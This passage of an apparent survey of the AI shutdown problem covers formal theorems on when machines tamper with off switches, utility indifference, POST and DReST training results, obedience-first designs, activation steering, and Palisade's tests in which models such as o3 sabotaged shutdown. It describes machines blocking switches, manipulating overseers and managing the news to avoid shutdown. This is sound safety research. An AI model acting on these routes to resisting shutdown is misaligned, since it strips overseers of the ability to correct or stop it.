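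Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case a knife edge because slight departures from it can break the guarantee. But slight departures affect only machines that are already close to the limit. If a machine expects its action to be worth 0 on average, an interaction of 0.15 won't stop it from waiting. An interaction can also make a machine wait when it would otherwise act. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 less than the sum of their separate values, a machine that expects 0.6 from its own action would act alone but wait if it knew that the other was going to act.

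The analysis covers machines that choose at the same time, with fixed beliefs and no way to communicate. The paper does not settle whether larger groups or repeated encounters would make coordination easier or harder. It recommends rewarding deference and keeping the effects of different machines' actions close to additive. Designers can also check a machine by estimating what its action would add if the others had already acted, then comparing the result with the single-machine limit.

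## Whether a request to stop changes what a machine prefers

Most of the machines discussed so far aimed at the person's good, and bypassed her when they expected to judge it better than she would. Designers may fail to give a machine that goal, so it matters whether a machine with some other goal would resist shutdown by default. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, assumes no particular goal, only that the machine's preferences are consistent in certain ways, and proves three theorems about what such a machine would do with its shutdown button.

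### When a preference leads to tampering

In the first theorem, the machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else, so tampering uses up no time or energy. The theorem has six conditions:

1. The machine's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to do or get next.
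3. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.
4. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind some probability moving from one to the other.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Thornley proves that a machine meeting all six conditions will reliably try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which nobody presses it. If the machine prefers the future that follows a press, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

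Under the third and fourth conditions, tampering doesn't change how good the machine considers the future with a press or the future without one. Its three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each future, and under the sixth condition it picks the action that makes its preferred future most likely. Even a slight preference is enough for it to tamper, because tampering has no downside here. The machine doesn't have to be an expected-utility maximiser, so the theorem covers more machines than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues.

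This theorem would not apply to a machine with no preference between the two futures. The second theorem shows why such machines are hard to find. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that whenever the machine prefers neither of two options, it values them exactly equally. Any improvement to one option then makes the machine prefer it.

Thornley's example is a machine that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. A short run with three facts might tie with a long run with two. The same short run can't also tie with a long run with three, because the machine prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. At most six of the 36 possible pairs are ties, so in at least 30 the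 machine has a preference about when it shuts down. A machine that cared less about the number of facts could have more ties, but it would be worse at its job.

Tampering with a real button would use up resources, which the third theorem takes into account. Suppose the fact-finding machine is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If it will be shut down tonight unless it spends all of today preventing that, it will give up today's 50 facts to stay on and find 101 tomorrow. Thornley proves that machines with complete preferences will, in some cases, make sacrifices like this to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed, and that more patient machines will sacrifice more.

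In this example, shutdown is certain unless the machine acts. If the chance of shutdown were only 10%, and the machine would find 101 facts tomorrow whenever it was still on, preventing shutdown would gain it about 10 facts on average. A machine that aimed only to find as many facts as possible wouldn't give up 50 facts to gain 10. Designers could therefore reduce tampering by making the machine give up more to do it, or by training machines to be impatient. But impatient machines are less useful, and Thornley leaves open whether people can always make tampering require a bigger sacrifice than a useful machine would accept.

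Thornley expects training a machine to dislike tampering to be at most part of a solution, even though this makes the third condition look like the easiest one to break. A machine penalised for blocking the button may learn only not to block it, and might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be strong enough in training but too weak when it later finds an unusually good opportunity. Nobody can currently inspect a system well enough to rule out either failure. Thornley's own remedy is to give up completeness instead.

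### A request as evidence

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof, but he objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the first theorem describes what a machine prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. He compares the machine to his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat it until he is asked to drop it, and then he prefers to drop it.

Thorstad extends Thornley's model so that a person may ask the machine to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change the machine's choice because it is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and because it gives a machine that cares about people's wishes a reason to comply.

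Suppose a machine runs a chemical plant. A day's production is worth +10 if the plant is sound, but on one day in a thousand a hidden fault will cause a leak, worth −1,000. Switching off is worth 0. Before anyone asks the machine to stop, continuing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about +9.

The operators ask the machine to stop on 90% of faulty days and 2% of sound ones. Over 100,000 days, they will make 90 requests on about 100 faulty days and 1,998 requests on 99,900 sound days. So 90 of the 2,088 requests, or 4.3%, will come on faulty days.

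| What the machine knows | Probability of a fault | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The operators have not yet checked the plant | 0.1% | +9.0 |
| The operators have checked and made no request | 0.01% | +9.9 |
| The operators have asked it to stop | 4.3% | −33.5 |

About 96% of the requests are false alarms, but the machine still does better to stop, because stopping is best whenever the probability of a fault is above about 1%.

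Thornley's theorem still holds for this machine. After the request, the machine prefers the future in which it is off, so the theorem implies that it will try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thornley counts that as a failure too, but Thorstad allows it.

In Thorstad's model the request always comes before the machine can tamper. A machine that can plan ahead might disable the button in the morning, while continuing still looks worth +9. The plant's machine has no reason to do this, because it averages about 9.7 a day if it stops whenever the operators ask and 9.0 if it always continues. It gains by leaving them able to stop it for the same reason that the machine with the newspapers gained by waiting for its owner.

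### Machines that the request does not persuade

If the machine cares only about production, and a leak would not reduce production, continuing is worth +10 whether or not there is a fault. The request still raises the machine's estimate of how likely someone is to press the button, so its only practical effect is to warn the machine that it may have to prevent the press.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which recognises that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of staying on to make two more, for an average of 1.2. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of staying on to make two, for an average of 1.8. It therefore prefers to resist, and knowing what people want doesn't change this because its goal doesn't include their wishes.

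However, a machine doesn't have to share all of people's values to respond to the request. The one at the chemical plant would still stop if it counted a leak as a loss of anything above 222, less than a quarter of the true figure. If the true loss were a million, it would need to count only about one part in 4,500 of it. This supports Thorstad's focus on catastrophes, where even slight concern for people can be enough. The loss must still be large compared with what the machine gains by continuing. At a 4.3% chance of a fault, it stops only if it counts the loss as at least 22 times the gain, so a machine that expected enormous gains would need to give the loss proportionally more weight.

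A machine that counts leaks as a loss may also treat the operators' requests as unreliable. A request changes its decision only if it estimates that the operators are at least ten times as likely to ask on a faulty day as on a sound one. In the original example they are 45 times as likely. If the machine instead estimates that they ask on 30% of sound days, a request raises the probability of a fault only to 0.3%, and continuing is still worth about +7. The machine will then ignore the request, whether the operators are really that nervous or it has misjudged them.

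Thorstad suggests letting people express how worried they are, which would reduce some of this distrust. Suppose the operators also have an emergency signal, which the machine believes they use on half of faulty days and on one sound day in a thousand. If they used it, the probability of a fault would rise to 33% and the value of continuing would fall to about −327. The signal would stop having this effect if the operators began using it to get their way on ordinary matters.

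*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out conditions under which a machine that serves the person is certain to shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what she has observed. The plant's operators raise false alarms, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, but the machine still has good reason to obey them.

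The machine may also have its own evidence, such as a test that a sound plant always passes and a faulty one passes 1% of the time. If the plant passes after the operators have asked the machine to stop, the probability of a fault falls to about 0.05%, continuing is worth +9.5, and the machine has a reason to continue against their wishes. Continuing is the right decision if the test is as reliable as the machine thinks, but if the fault has also damaged the test, the machine will overrule the operators when they are right.

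Many shutdowns have nothing to do with faults. If the operators want to save electricity over the weekend and say so, their request is no evidence of a leak. A machine that cares only about production and leaks would then have no reason to stop, and would still value continuing at about +9.

Respect for people's wishes could make a machine stop in this case. The machine would stop for the weekend if it counted ignoring a request as a loss of more than 9, but a loss of 5 would be too small. Such a machine breaks Thornley's third condition, because its preferences depend on whether it tampered after being asked to stop, and not only on the results. But this respect has to be both general enough and strong enough, and Thornley thinks designers can't currently check either.

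### Which kind of machine training produces

Thorstad recognises that his reply depends on what the machine believes and cares about. He argues that defending the claim that machines would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe requires assuming that they badly misunderstand human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He considers this a substantial assumption, and thinks Thornley's doubts about creating machines that always do what people want fall well short of supporting it. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but would not eat him.

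Thorstad also examines an attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar to show that trained machines are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that a machine is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to the best behaviour in training. They take a goal under which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state the machine could keep returning to. If the machine gives enough weight to future rewards, shutting down is no longer best under the new goal. The swap affects only situations the machine never met in training, so by their assumption it is equally likely to learn either goal. If there are many such states, goals that favour shutdown are a small minority.

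Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, and adding more ways to misuse the snake hardly changes that. He argues that current AI systems also apply lessons to new cases, so a machine could learn to honour shutdown requests in general. In his other 2026 paper, Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

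He is right that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which one training will produce. But a machine that applies what it learned to new cases may have learned the wrong lesson. If operators in training asked for shutdown only when something had visibly gone wrong, the machine might learn to stop when asked, or to stop when it detects a problem itself. The two lessons lead to the same behaviour until the operators notice a fault that the machine can't detect.

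Thornley's 2025 paper came out before Thorstad's reply, but its introduction offers part of an answer. It gives four reasons why training might fail to produce a machine that does what people want, or one reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Designers may reward the wrong behaviour. The machine may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards. People can't check which lesson it has learned, and it might start working against them partway through training. The paper adds that an aversion to resisting shutdown is complicated to teach, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not.

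These reasons make it plausible that some machines will give too little weight to people's losses to stop when asked. They don't show how common such machines would be, and they don't provide what Thorstad asks for, which is evidence that many would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thornley, by contrast, is looking for a design that allows shutdown even if the machine's goal has turned out badly. A designer who doesn't know how much weight a machine gives to people's losses can't count on a request to stop it, even if most machines would comply.

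## Designs that stop shutdown from being weighed against the task

A machine that is unsure of its goal accepts shutdown only while it expects the person's judgment to help. Several researchers have looked for designs that don't depend on that expectation, so that a machine wouldn't interfere with its off switch even if it had the wrong goal and expected no benefit from being shut down.

Consider a machine that collects coins. It can leave its switch alone, or it can give up one coin to block it:

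| The machine's choice | Coins if someone presses | Coins if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Blocks the switch | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

A machine that maximises its expected number of coins blocks the switch. Blocking leaves it with one coin fewer whether or not someone presses the switch, but makes the longer run, in which it collects more coins, much more likely.

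### Paying the machine for what shutdown takes away

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined people guarding against a dangerous AI by keeping a finger on a detonator. This would make things only slightly harder for a very intelligent AI, which would then have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed instead making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

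Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this for shutdown. They give the machine two utility functions: *U*<sub>N</sub> for its normal goal, and *U*<sub>S</sub>, which is highest if it shuts down after a press. If nobody presses, the machine receives *U*<sub>N</sub>. If someone does, it receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus a correction, *f*, which depends on the action *a* that it took beforehand:

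*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

The first term adds the value the machine would have expected without a press of the shutdown button, and the second subtracts the value it expects after one.

In the coin example, let *U*<sub>S</sub> count the coins collected before the press, with a large penalty if the machine keeps running. If the machine leaves the switch alone, *f* is 4 − 1 = 3, so it receives 1 + 3 = 4 after a press and 4 without one. If it blocks the switch, *f* is 3 − 0 = 3, and it receives 3 in both cases. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Because its payoff is the same with or without a press, it won't give up even a fraction of a coin to change the chance of one. After a press, the machine can't alter *f*, and it maximizes *U*<sub>S</sub> by shutting down.

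A fixed bonus for shutting down would be simpler, but it would have to be exactly the right size. If it were too small, the machine would prevent the button press, and if it were too large, the machine would try to cause one. The right size would also change whenever the machine's prospects did, for example if it won a lottery. The correction avoids this by changing with the machine's expectations.

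Soares and colleagues then showed that the same cancellation leaves the machine with no reason to keep its switch working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the switch would lower *U*<sub>N</sub> by 0.1. Leaving that feature out would lower *U*<sub>S</sub> by 1,000 if someone pressed the switch. But *f* would rise enough to offset that loss, so the machine leaves the feature out to avoid losing the 0.1. This violates their requirement that any new systems the machine builds also obey shutdown commands. They see a conflict between that requirement and the requirement that the machine otherwise pursue its normal goal, because a machine that pursued only its normal goal would give up none of it to keep a switch working.

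The correction can also give the machine a reason to press its own switch. In another of their examples, a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The machine could also build a small arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the machine's expected utility given no press would be 10, and the correction would give it 10 after tails as well. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. A machine that couldn't reach its switch might commit itself to provoking a press after bad news. It would also have a reason to remove any mechanism that shut it down after good news.

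Until the shutdown button is pressed, the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one that believes nobody will press it. It turns down 5 coins today for 6 tomorrow, even if people will almost certainly switch it off tonight. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version does give the machine a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but still leads it to take bad gambles of this kind.

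They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might stop the machine from managing the news. The machine's neglect of the switch looked harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. Even with a perfect correction, designers would still have to define what counts as shutting down. A machine in the middle of a construction job might endanger people nearby if it dropped the controls at once, but dismantling its work safely could mean staying active for days.

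### Ranking only runs of the same length

Thornley's design removes the comparison that gives the machine a reason to block its off switch. Under POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories), the machine has preferences between many pairs of runs that last equally long before shutdown, but no preference between any two runs of different lengths. Thornley defines a machine as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random.

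A POST machine that prefers more coins always picks a long run with 4 coins over a long run with 3. It chooses at random between a short run with 1 coin and either of the long runs. These preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's theorems about machines that tamper with their shutdown switches don't apply to the design.

Thornley argues that such a machine need not decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside simple test environments, no action settles how long a run will last. Blocking the switch leaves some chance of a press, and leaving it alone leaves some chance that nobody presses it. Both options therefore cover the same possible run lengths, so the machine can prefer one to the other.

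To derive that preference, he adds the condition that a machine with no preference among several outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. He expects competent machines to meet it. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour an ice cream shop's prize wheel lands on, for example, has no reason to bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. A POST machine that meets the condition will never give up anything to make a longer or shorter run more likely, which Thornley calls Neutrality.

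In the coin example, pressing the switch makes the run short. Leaving the switch alone yields 1 coin in a short run and 4 in a long run, while blocking it yields 0 and 3. Because leaving it alone is better at each length, a POST machine does that. Even if the machine correctly predicts that blocking would cut the chance of a short run from 0.5 to 0.1, that prediction does not affect its choice.

Many useful decisions mean doing worse in a short run to do better in a long one. A machine might be able to take 1 coin today and earn nothing tomorrow, or invest, earning nothing today and 3 coins tomorrow. Taking the coin is better if shutdown comes tonight, and investing is better if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the machine adds up each option's expected utility for every possible run length and picks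 the option with the highest total. Here, taking the coin scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the machine invests.

Designers can give some run lengths more weight than others, so that the machine acts as if a short run were, say, half as likely as a long one. The weights must stay the same whatever the machine does. It then behaves as a person might if she were certain that nothing she did could affect her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save for the future, but she wouldn't spend anything on staying alive.

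With equal weights, this machine would take 5 coins today over 6 tomorrow, because 5 + 5 is more than 0 + 6. Unlike the machine with the correction term, it allows for the possibility that its run might be short.

A neutral robot can also protect itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not shut down in this sense, and its run continues with nothing achieved. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot has an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0 if it crosses a busy road immediately, and is certain of 3 if it waits for a gap in the traffic, so a neutral robot waits.

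### Training programs and language models to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins before a time limit, and each grid has a button that delays shutdown. An agent can collect the coins within reach in the time it has, or press the button and go for others.

The training method is called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). Each agent plays the same grid 32 times, without remembering how long its earlier runs lasted. Its reward is the share of the available coins that it collects, multiplied by

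λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup>

where λ is 0.9 for these agents, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how many earlier runs had the length it has now chosen. If the first two runs were both short, a third short run multiplies the reward by 0.9 and a long one multiplies it by about 1.11. Varying the length pays, but an agent that can't remember its choices can't take turns, so it has to choose at random. Some of the same researchers had already proved that the best policy under this reward is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at that length.

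Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids whose designs had not appeared in training in any form. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of such grids and tested it on 1,000 more. Usefulness is the number of coins collected divided by the number available at the chosen length. The neutrality score ranges from 0, if the same length is always chosen, to 1, if both are chosen equally often.

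| System | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agents | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO agents | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C agents | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C agents | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

An agent that chose one of the two lengths 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality, so the grid agents were some way from an even split. The language model came closer. In one set of 1,000 test questions, it pressed the button and took the better coin 436 times, left the button alone and took the coin within reach 564 times, and never chose the three worse options. With ordinary training instead, it pressed the button every time.

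The grid agents trained with DReST were also more useful on new grids than the ordinary agents, although they were less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. The extra repetitions didn't slow the grid agents' learning, but the language model took much longer to reach full usefulness than with ordinary training.

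Another test was closer to shutdown. In each of 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer, which would increase its expected reward but reduce oversight, or leave the overseer alone, which would earn more at any given run length. It chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST. This is a large drop, but a neutral model should never influence the overseer, because doing so earns less at every length. A model would also choose to influence the overseer about 47% of the time if it had only learned to pick at random whenever a question mentioned time, and had learned nothing about giving up reward for more time. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether training on POST leads to Neutrality+ when lengths are uncertain, which the overseer result puts in doubt.

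### Objections to neutral machines

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares the neutral machine to a man deciding whether to pay his taxes. The man reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying or he won't, and that in both cases he would rather have kept the money, so he should not pay. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

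Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. This reasoning misleads the tax dodger because he would rather pay his taxes and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. A POST machine has no preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake when it reasons this way.

That argument defends the agent's consistency, but the person who wanted coins still gets fewer, averaging 2.5 instead of 2.7 in the opening example. In Thorstad's grids, where pressing the button is certain to extend the run, the loss has no upper limit. If the short run yields 1 coin and the long one 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages 50.5. Both would get the maximum usefulness score, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the measure because maximising coins would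 require the agent to prefer long runs, which is the preference they are trying to remove.

When a machine that satisfies Neutrality+ is uncertain how long it will run, it doesn't pick at random, so Thorstad's grids overstate how erratic it would be. But it will never give up anything to get more time, even if the person would gladly allow it. If it had to send a message by five o'clock to keep working overnight, it wouldn't, because the effort would leave it slightly worse off for each length of time it might run.

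A neutral machine can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it works honestly, it has a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1%. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3, but the machine steals because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not it stays on. Thornley accepts this as a drawback but replies that the machine will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to count illegal acts as a loss, and repeat this until its recklessness stops doing harm. This reply is convincing for stolen money but doesn't help with damage that people can't undo, since the prospect of being switched off for such damage doesn't deter a neutral machine.

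Thornley also considers cases where a neutral machine might still resist:

- **By accident.** A machine that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Several independent ways of shutting it down would make this much less dangerous.
- **Because success is informative.** Suppose surviving after resisting would be evidence that the machine is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips later instead of 2. Resisting then looks better in a long run. Thornley expects a machine that reasons this way to put very little effort into resisting, because succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, and such weak attempts would rarely work.
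- **By arranging things in advance.** Like the machine with the correction term, a neutral machine can manage the news. In one example, it could build a robot that will block shutdown only if a coin toss goes well, which raises its average in the longer runs from 2.5 to 3.33. If the robot costs 1 to build, that average falls to 2.33 and the average in the shorter runs falls from 2 to 1, so it doesn't build it.
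- **Through other machines.** It might build helpers that are not neutral. Thornley thinks it would usually copy itself, since that is easy and produces neutral helpers, whereas training a different kind would take effort that people could notice.

These replies depend on resistance having some drawback for the machine. If it had none, a neutral machine would have no preference about blocking the switch and might block it at random. Thornley expects resistance nearly always to use some time or energy, and suggests that designers add further drawbacks. For instance, they could train the machine to dislike tampering, and even a weak dislike would be enough to stop a neutral machine from blocking the switch.

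Incomplete preferences have a weakness related to that of Omohundro's traveller who goes round in circles. A POST machine due to have a long run with 4 coins might swap it for a short run with 1 coin, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a long run with 3. It would then have something it likes less than what it started with, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley answers that the machine can avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider keeping to such a plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

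The case for POST over simply training a machine to want the right things depends on POST being easier to teach. Thornley's reasons for thinking it is easier are that trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts and that the rule is simple. Cullen and colleagues list this claim as a hypothesis they have yet to test. If the claim is wrong, training that fails to give a machine good values would probably fail to make it neutral too.

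### Putting obedience first

Nayebi's design still compares shutdown with the task. It gives the machine five separate goals, each with its own score, and sets the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to obey. The weights below are an example that meets Nayebi's conditions.

| Goal, in order | How the machine scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 100 |
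| Access to the switch | 0 if shutdown remains as achievable as if the machine had done nothing, otherwise down to −1 | 80 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 if any is false | 60 |
| Caution | 0 if it leaves other options as open as they would have been, otherwise down to −1 | 50 |
| The task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

Choosing to wait instead of acting raises the weighted deference score from −100 to 100, a gain of 200. Truthfulness, caution and the task could together offset at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 of that gain, so waiting still scores higher by at least 10. The weights also protect truthfulness by a margin of 50, and caution by a margin of 5 if the smallest breach of caution scores −0.5.

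Nayebi proves that, in a single round, a machine that has exactly these goals and plans perfectly will always wait for the person, leave the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and will do the task as well as it can within those limits. If the person also stops every plan that she expects to do more harm than shutting down, and being off is not itself harmful, the machine will do her no harm on average.

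A real machine would have to learn its goals and would make mistakes. Nayebi's bound for this case is

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε<sub>control</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>)

The three Δs are the margins, here 10, 50 and 5. The control error, ε<sub>control</sub>, is how far the machine's plan falls short of the best one, and the model error, ε<sub>model</sub>, is the largest mistake in its learned score. If both are 0.02, the chance of a failure is at most 0.32 × 0.1 = 3.2%. The model error has to be small in every possible situation, including any not seen in training.

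The theorem for several rounds also covers new agents that the machine creates, which have to inherit the same five goals. For *T* rounds, the bound becomes

P(failure) ≤ *C* × (ε<sub>control</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>)

where γ is how much the machine values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now, and *C* is the sum of the margins' reciprocals after subtracting 2*B*γ/(1 − γ) from each margin. *B* is the largest total the five goals can contribute in one round, which is 300 with the weights above. The subtraction allows for the possibility that a machine will break a rule now in order to score more later.

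Every margin must stay positive after this subtraction, so the theorem applies only to extremely short-sighted machines. With these weights, γ must be below about 0.008. Other weights can't raise that limit much. The margin for caution can never exceed the weight on caution, and the required ordering makes *B* more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must always be below 0.1. The last factor therefore grows more than tenfold with each extra round. Even at a γ of 0.1, it is 1 for one round, 11 for two and 111 for three. With no errors, the bound is zero for any number of rounds, but with realistic errors it soon rises above 100% and guarantees nothing.

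Nayebi also considers machines whose goals an attacker has rewritten, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever break the rules. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. A machine could obey while it runs some program in the background and disobey once the program finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether any such machine would ever disobey could therefore also determine whether any program would finish.

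This rules out a universal checker with no time limit, but not proofs that a particular machine is safe or designs that are easier to check. Nayebi shows that an algorithm can efficiently check a machine's behaviour over a fixed number of steps without revealing the machine's internal workings. The check doesn't cover any later steps.

The machine is less useful because it has to ask before every action, as Freedman and Gleave's household robot does, and has to obey people even when it has good reason to think they are mistaken. Nayebi presents the design as a guide to what developers should measure and train, and says it is not ready to use with current language models.

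### Changing the answer from outside

Operators could also leave a system's goals as they are and intervene when it is about to refuse shutdown. Davaripour (2026) tested this on a very small language model in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. The method, activation steering, adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing what it learned in training.

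The model read short scenarios and chose between two answers. In the shutdown scenarios, one answer accepted the shutdown and the other kept the process running. A separate detector estimated the probability that each scenario was about shutdown. If that probability was at least 45% and the model favored the answer that kept the process running, the procedure tried five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest. It used the first that changed the answer without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. Davaripour chose this procedure from 160 candidate rules using 240 training scenarios, then tested it on 80 validation scenarios and 192 held-out ones, each with the answers in both orders.

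The procedure changed four answers, two in each test set, and each change occurred with only one ordering of the answers. All four were in scenarios where the model itself faced shutdown. Shutdown scenarios made up half of the held-out set and were presented 192 times, with two changed answers, although some answers needed no change because the model already accepted shutdown. The detector recognised 75% of the held-out shutdown cases, and 90% of the cases it flagged did involve shutdown. Its eight false alarms didn't change any answers.

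Steering did almost no damage to unrelated answers, but it also had very little effect. Davaripour notes that trying five strengths gives the procedure several chances to succeed, so a fair test would compare the steering direction with another method given as many attempts. The model only chose between answers and had no process to protect. A system that can interfere with its switch might also be able to interfere with the steering.

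### What each design gives up and assumes

| Design | Loss of usefulness | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Plans as if nobody will press the switch, and may shut itself down after bad news | The machine computes the correction accurately, and designers find another way to keep the switch working |
| POST | Won't spend anything on extra time, even when people want it to, and ignores the risk that its actions will get it switched off | Training makes the machine neutral in unfamiliar situations, and resisting always has a price |
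| Obedience ranked first | Asks before every action and obeys mistaken people | The machine learns all five goals with very small errors and plans almost perfectly |
| Activation steering | Very little in the one small test | The detector recognises the situation, steering changes the answer, and the system can't turn either off |

POST is the least demanding design to train, since trainers don't have to describe obedience, honesty or harm, and it is the only one of the first three designs that anyone cited here has tried on a language model. Its drawbacks are also easiest for a developer to accept when a task has a natural end. A machine asked to solve ten problems seldom needs to keep itself running longer, but one that runs a power station does. For the power station, a developer might accept the constant questions of a machine that puts obedience first, if the operators could answer them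 quickly enough.

Developers can also instruct a language model, in its prompt, to put shutdown ahead of its task. This requires no new training, but whether the model follows the instruction depends on the training it has already had.

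## Language models told to shut down before their task is finished

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI safety, tested instructions of this kind in 2025 by giving language models a set of maths problems and warning them partway through that the computer they were working on was about to shut down. A model that allowed this could not finish the set, which put it in much the same position as Russell's coffee robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test with clearer instructions and disputed what Palisade's results meant. In 2026 another group tested models on a task that, if done properly, would cause a different model to be shut down. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026, and Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues have since tested newer ones in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

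### The maths test

The problems were simple, and a model requested each one with a short command. After the first few, it received a notice that its next request would start a program that shut the computer down. It could make the request and leave the remaining problems unfinished, or interfere with the program and keep working.

Shutdown resistance means behaviour that avoids, delays or ignores a shutdown, whatever the reason. Palisade used a narrower measure, counting a run as resistance only if the model went on to answer more problems.

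Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the first results for o3, then OpenAI's most capable model. It interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It had not been told to accept a shutdown in those runs, so the figure measures its default behavior rather than disobedience. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

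Two other OpenAI models interfered in some runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given that instruction. Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never interfered, with or without it. All these models faced the same unfinished task, so the task alone can't explain why o3 interfered and Claude Opus 4 did not. The difference presumably comes from how the companies trained them.

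Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade released a full study of thirteen models in September 2025 and published the journal version in January 2026. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions did not tell them to allow it. He does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

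### How the wording changed the rates

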